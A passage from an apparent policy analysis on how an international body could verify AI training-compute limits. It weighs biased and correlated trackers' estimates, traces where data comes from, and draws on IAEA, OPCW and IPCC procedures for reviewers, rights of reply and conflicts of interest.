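A report from the neutral source raises the probability of a breach to 47 percent, while one from the source inclined to accuse raises it only to 23 percent. In 100 cases, 10 of them breaches, the second source would correctly report 8 breaches and wrongly report 27. A verification body could reasonably respond with 35 private questions, but 27 false public accusations might end the agreement.

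A report of a breach from the reluctant source is the most informative of the three. If a Chinese state institute reported that a Chinese developer had exceeded the limit, the body should take this more seriously than the same report from an American institute. But the Chinese institute's silence would lower the probability of a breach only to 6 percent, compared with 2 percent for silence from the neutral source, because the reluctant source misses most breaches.

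A verification body often won't know which way a source is biased. SemiAnalysis, for example, has clients with opposing interests. The cautious approach is then to treat an accusation as if it came from a source inclined to accuse, and silence as if it came from a source reluctant to accuse. The body could replace these assumptions with measured error rates if it had a record of the source's past estimates or ran a series of blind tests.

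Rival states will also disagree because they start from different probabilities. A government that already puts the chance of a breach at 30 percent should move to 77 percent after the neutral source's report, while an ally of the accused that starts at 1 percent should move only to 7 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly. The body should therefore publish its estimates of $s$ and $f$, so that governments can at least agree on how strong the evidence is.

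### Four trackers with one supplier

Several trackers that agree seem more convincing than one, but they may all have copied the same mistake. If $n$ equally precise sources have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the average of their estimates is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. For four trackers with a correlation of 0.7, the formula gives $4/3.1$, or about 1.3. Adding more trackers of the same kind hardly helps, because even a thousand of them would be worth only about 1.4 independent ones.

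This could decide a close case. Suppose the treaty limit is $10^{26}$ operations and the trackers' estimates average $1.2 \times 10^{26}$, each with a typical error of 20 percent. The table shows the chance that the state has stayed within the limit, assuming that errors follow a normal distribution and ignoring any earlier opinion about the state.

| Evidence | Typical error of the average | Chance that the state complied |
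|---|---|---|
| One tracker | 20% | 20% |
| Four trackers, correlation 0.7 | 18% | 17% |
| Four independent trackers | 10% | 5% |

Someone who mistook the correlated trackers for independent ones would estimate a 1 in 20 chance of accusing an innocent state, when the real chance would be about 1 in 6.

When a finding is a number, a shared data supplier is usually more dangerous than a shared funder. If two trackers get their chip counts from the same analyst and the analyst is wrong, both trackers will be wrong. Trackers funded by the same foundation may still collect their data separately, although they could choose similar topics, hire people with similar views and hesitate to report the same unwelcome results.

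### Tracing a figure to its origin

If four trackers have estimated the size of the same training run, for example, the verification body can check whether their estimates share sources by asking each tracker where it got every input.

| Input | Tracker A | Tracker B | Tracker C | Tracker D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | An analyst's shipment figures | Tracker A's dataset | The same analyst's figures | Its own count from customs records |
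| Share of peak speed reached | A developer's 2025 paper | Tracker A's dataset | The same paper | Its own tests on similar chips |
| Length of the run | Satellite pictures | Tracker A's dataset | A newspaper report | Power company records |

Tracker B added nothing to Tracker A's estimate. Tracker C got the length of the run from a different source, but took the two more uncertain inputs from Tracker A's sources. The verification body therefore has roughly two independent estimates, and it should give Tracker D's about as much weight as the other three combined if the estimates are equally precise.

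Trackers may not know where their suppliers got the data, so the body should trace each input back to whoever did the original count or measurement. It can then vary one input, such as the analyst's shipment figures, by 10 percent and see which estimates change. It can also look for shared mistakes. If two trackers give the same wrong opening date for a data center, one probably copied the other or both used the same article.

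A verification body can start by checking organizations' public funding pages for joint work. Epoch AI's page lists a report on the cost of AI development produced with the AI Index, Stanford University's annual review of AI. A body that found similar cost estimates from both organizations should not count them as two independent estimates. The page also lists a joint report on the energy demand of AI training with EPRI, a research institute for the electric power industry. These partnerships probably improved the figures, but they leave fewer organizations that could check them independently.

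The body could also measure directly how correlated the trackers' errors are, by comparing them whenever a company reveals the true size of a training run. Trackers that repeatedly err in the same direction by similar amounts should count as partly the same source, even if nobody can find what connects them.

### Getting rival states to accept a finding

A correct finding may still fail if the accused state's allies think that state's enemies produced it. Each party should therefore be able to name qualified people to a list of reviewers before any dispute begins, when it does not know whether it will be the accuser or the accused. For each case, the body would choose some reviewers from each side and some from states with less at stake.

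The reviewers should not need to be unanimous, because that requirement would let the accused state's nominee block every finding. Reviewers who disagree could attach a dissent. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may attach differing observations to their report, and the IPCC requires its lead authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus.

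States will also want to reject particular people. Iran has removed several IAEA inspectors from its approved list, and its Permanent Mission defended this as a sovereign right and pointed out that many others remained. Such a right makes inspections easier to accept, but a state can use it to remove the inspectors who know its program best. An AI agreement could let each state reject a fixed number of reviewers a year without giving a reason.

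A verification body could assign each measurement to two evaluators, one inclined to accuse and the other reluctant to. An American and a Chinese state institute would be an obvious pair for a case about a Chinese developer. With the same illustrative rates and 10 percent starting point as before, and assuming the two evaluators' errors are independent, the four possible outcomes are as follows.

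| Evaluator inclined to accuse | Evaluator reluctant to accuse | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a breach | Reports a breach | 86% |
| Reports none | Reports a breach | 39% |
| Reports a breach | Reports none | 15% |
| Reports none | Reports none | 2% |

When two evaluators with opposed interests agree, their finding is much more persuasive than a report from one neutral source. But both would report a real breach only 32 percent of the time, because the reluctant evaluator misses so many. If the verification body could act only when both reported a breach, it would fail to act on about two thirds of breaches. It should therefore inspect when they disagree rather than close the case.

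The accused state also needs a right of reply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors show the state their preliminary findings within 24 hours of finishing an inspection and write their final report within 10 days. The state's written comments go into an annex to the report. If doubts remain, the OPCW's director-general asks the state for clarification. If the doubts persist or the facts suggest a breach, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a body of member states.

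Iran said the IAEA's 2025 report contained allegations that inspectors had never raised with it, including one about containers for uranium gas at Varamin. An AI verification body could prevent this complaint by giving a state the chance to answer each allegation before including it in a final report. The reply needs a deadline, such as 30 days, because a state could otherwise finish a 90-day training run before responding. The state should be able to correct factual errors but not to approve the conclusions.

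Even a careful procedure will sometimes produce a wrong finding, so the body needs a way to withdraw it. The IPCC lets outsiders report errors, and if its authors dispute a reported error, it can appoint at least three experts who did not work on the chapter. Its procedure covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had. An AI body should also reopen a case when new information appears, such as a developer's records of how efficiently its chips ran.

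### Whether any usable sources would remain

A verification body that excluded every source with a conflict of interest would have almost nothing left to use, since it would have to exclude METR, Epoch AI, CAISI and SemiAnalysis. A new organization with no ties to companies, investors or governments would lack the access and experience that make these organizations useful.

The IAP, a global network of science academies, has faced the same difficulty. It found that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts of interest, and it decided against rigid rules for choosing its expert panels. It also warned that accusations of bias can undermine a report even when the panel is fully competent.

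The graded procedure separates those who supply evidence from those who judge it. An organization with a conflict may submit a finding, explain its method and answer questions, but its staff, funders and clients should not sit on the panel that evaluates the finding. The IPCC has a similar rule that people who help write a report should avoid being in a position to approve its text on behalf of a government. The verification body can be strict about judges because it needs far fewer judges than sources.

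### Pressure on trackers whose figures become official

Official use could also damage the trackers. At present, a government that dislikes one of Epoch AI's estimates can usually ignore it. If the estimate could set off an investigation, the government would have a reason to threaten the tracker's funding, hack its computers or feed it false data. Companies might stop publishing the details that trackers rely on. A nonprofit's employees don't have the status of IAEA staff, who are barred from taking instructions from outside the agency. A government that pressures IAEA staff is interfering with an international body.

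Pressure could distort a tracker's estimate without anyone lying. In the earlier example of 30,000 chips, the state is in breach if the chips ran at 50 percent of their peak speed. At 40 percent, an equally defensible assumption, the total is $9.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, just under the limit. A tracker that feared an international dispute could choose 40 percent and sincerely consider it a sensible compromise.

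This seems a more serious worry than a shortage of sources, because it would also make the figures less useful to everyone else. The body could reduce the danger by asking trackers for their observations, such as the number of chips and the dates of the run, instead of a verdict. Trackers would publish these with a range for anything they had to assume. The body would choose the efficiency figure itself and take responsibility for the result. Pooled funding would also make it harder for one government or company to punish a tracker by withdrawing its money.

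The body should also collect some evidence of its own, for example by buying satellite images directly, as the IAEA does. A government gains little from intimidating a tracker if the body can reach the same result without the tracker's data. The body should save a dated copy of every dataset it uses, so a tracker that revised a figure after a threat would have to explain the change.
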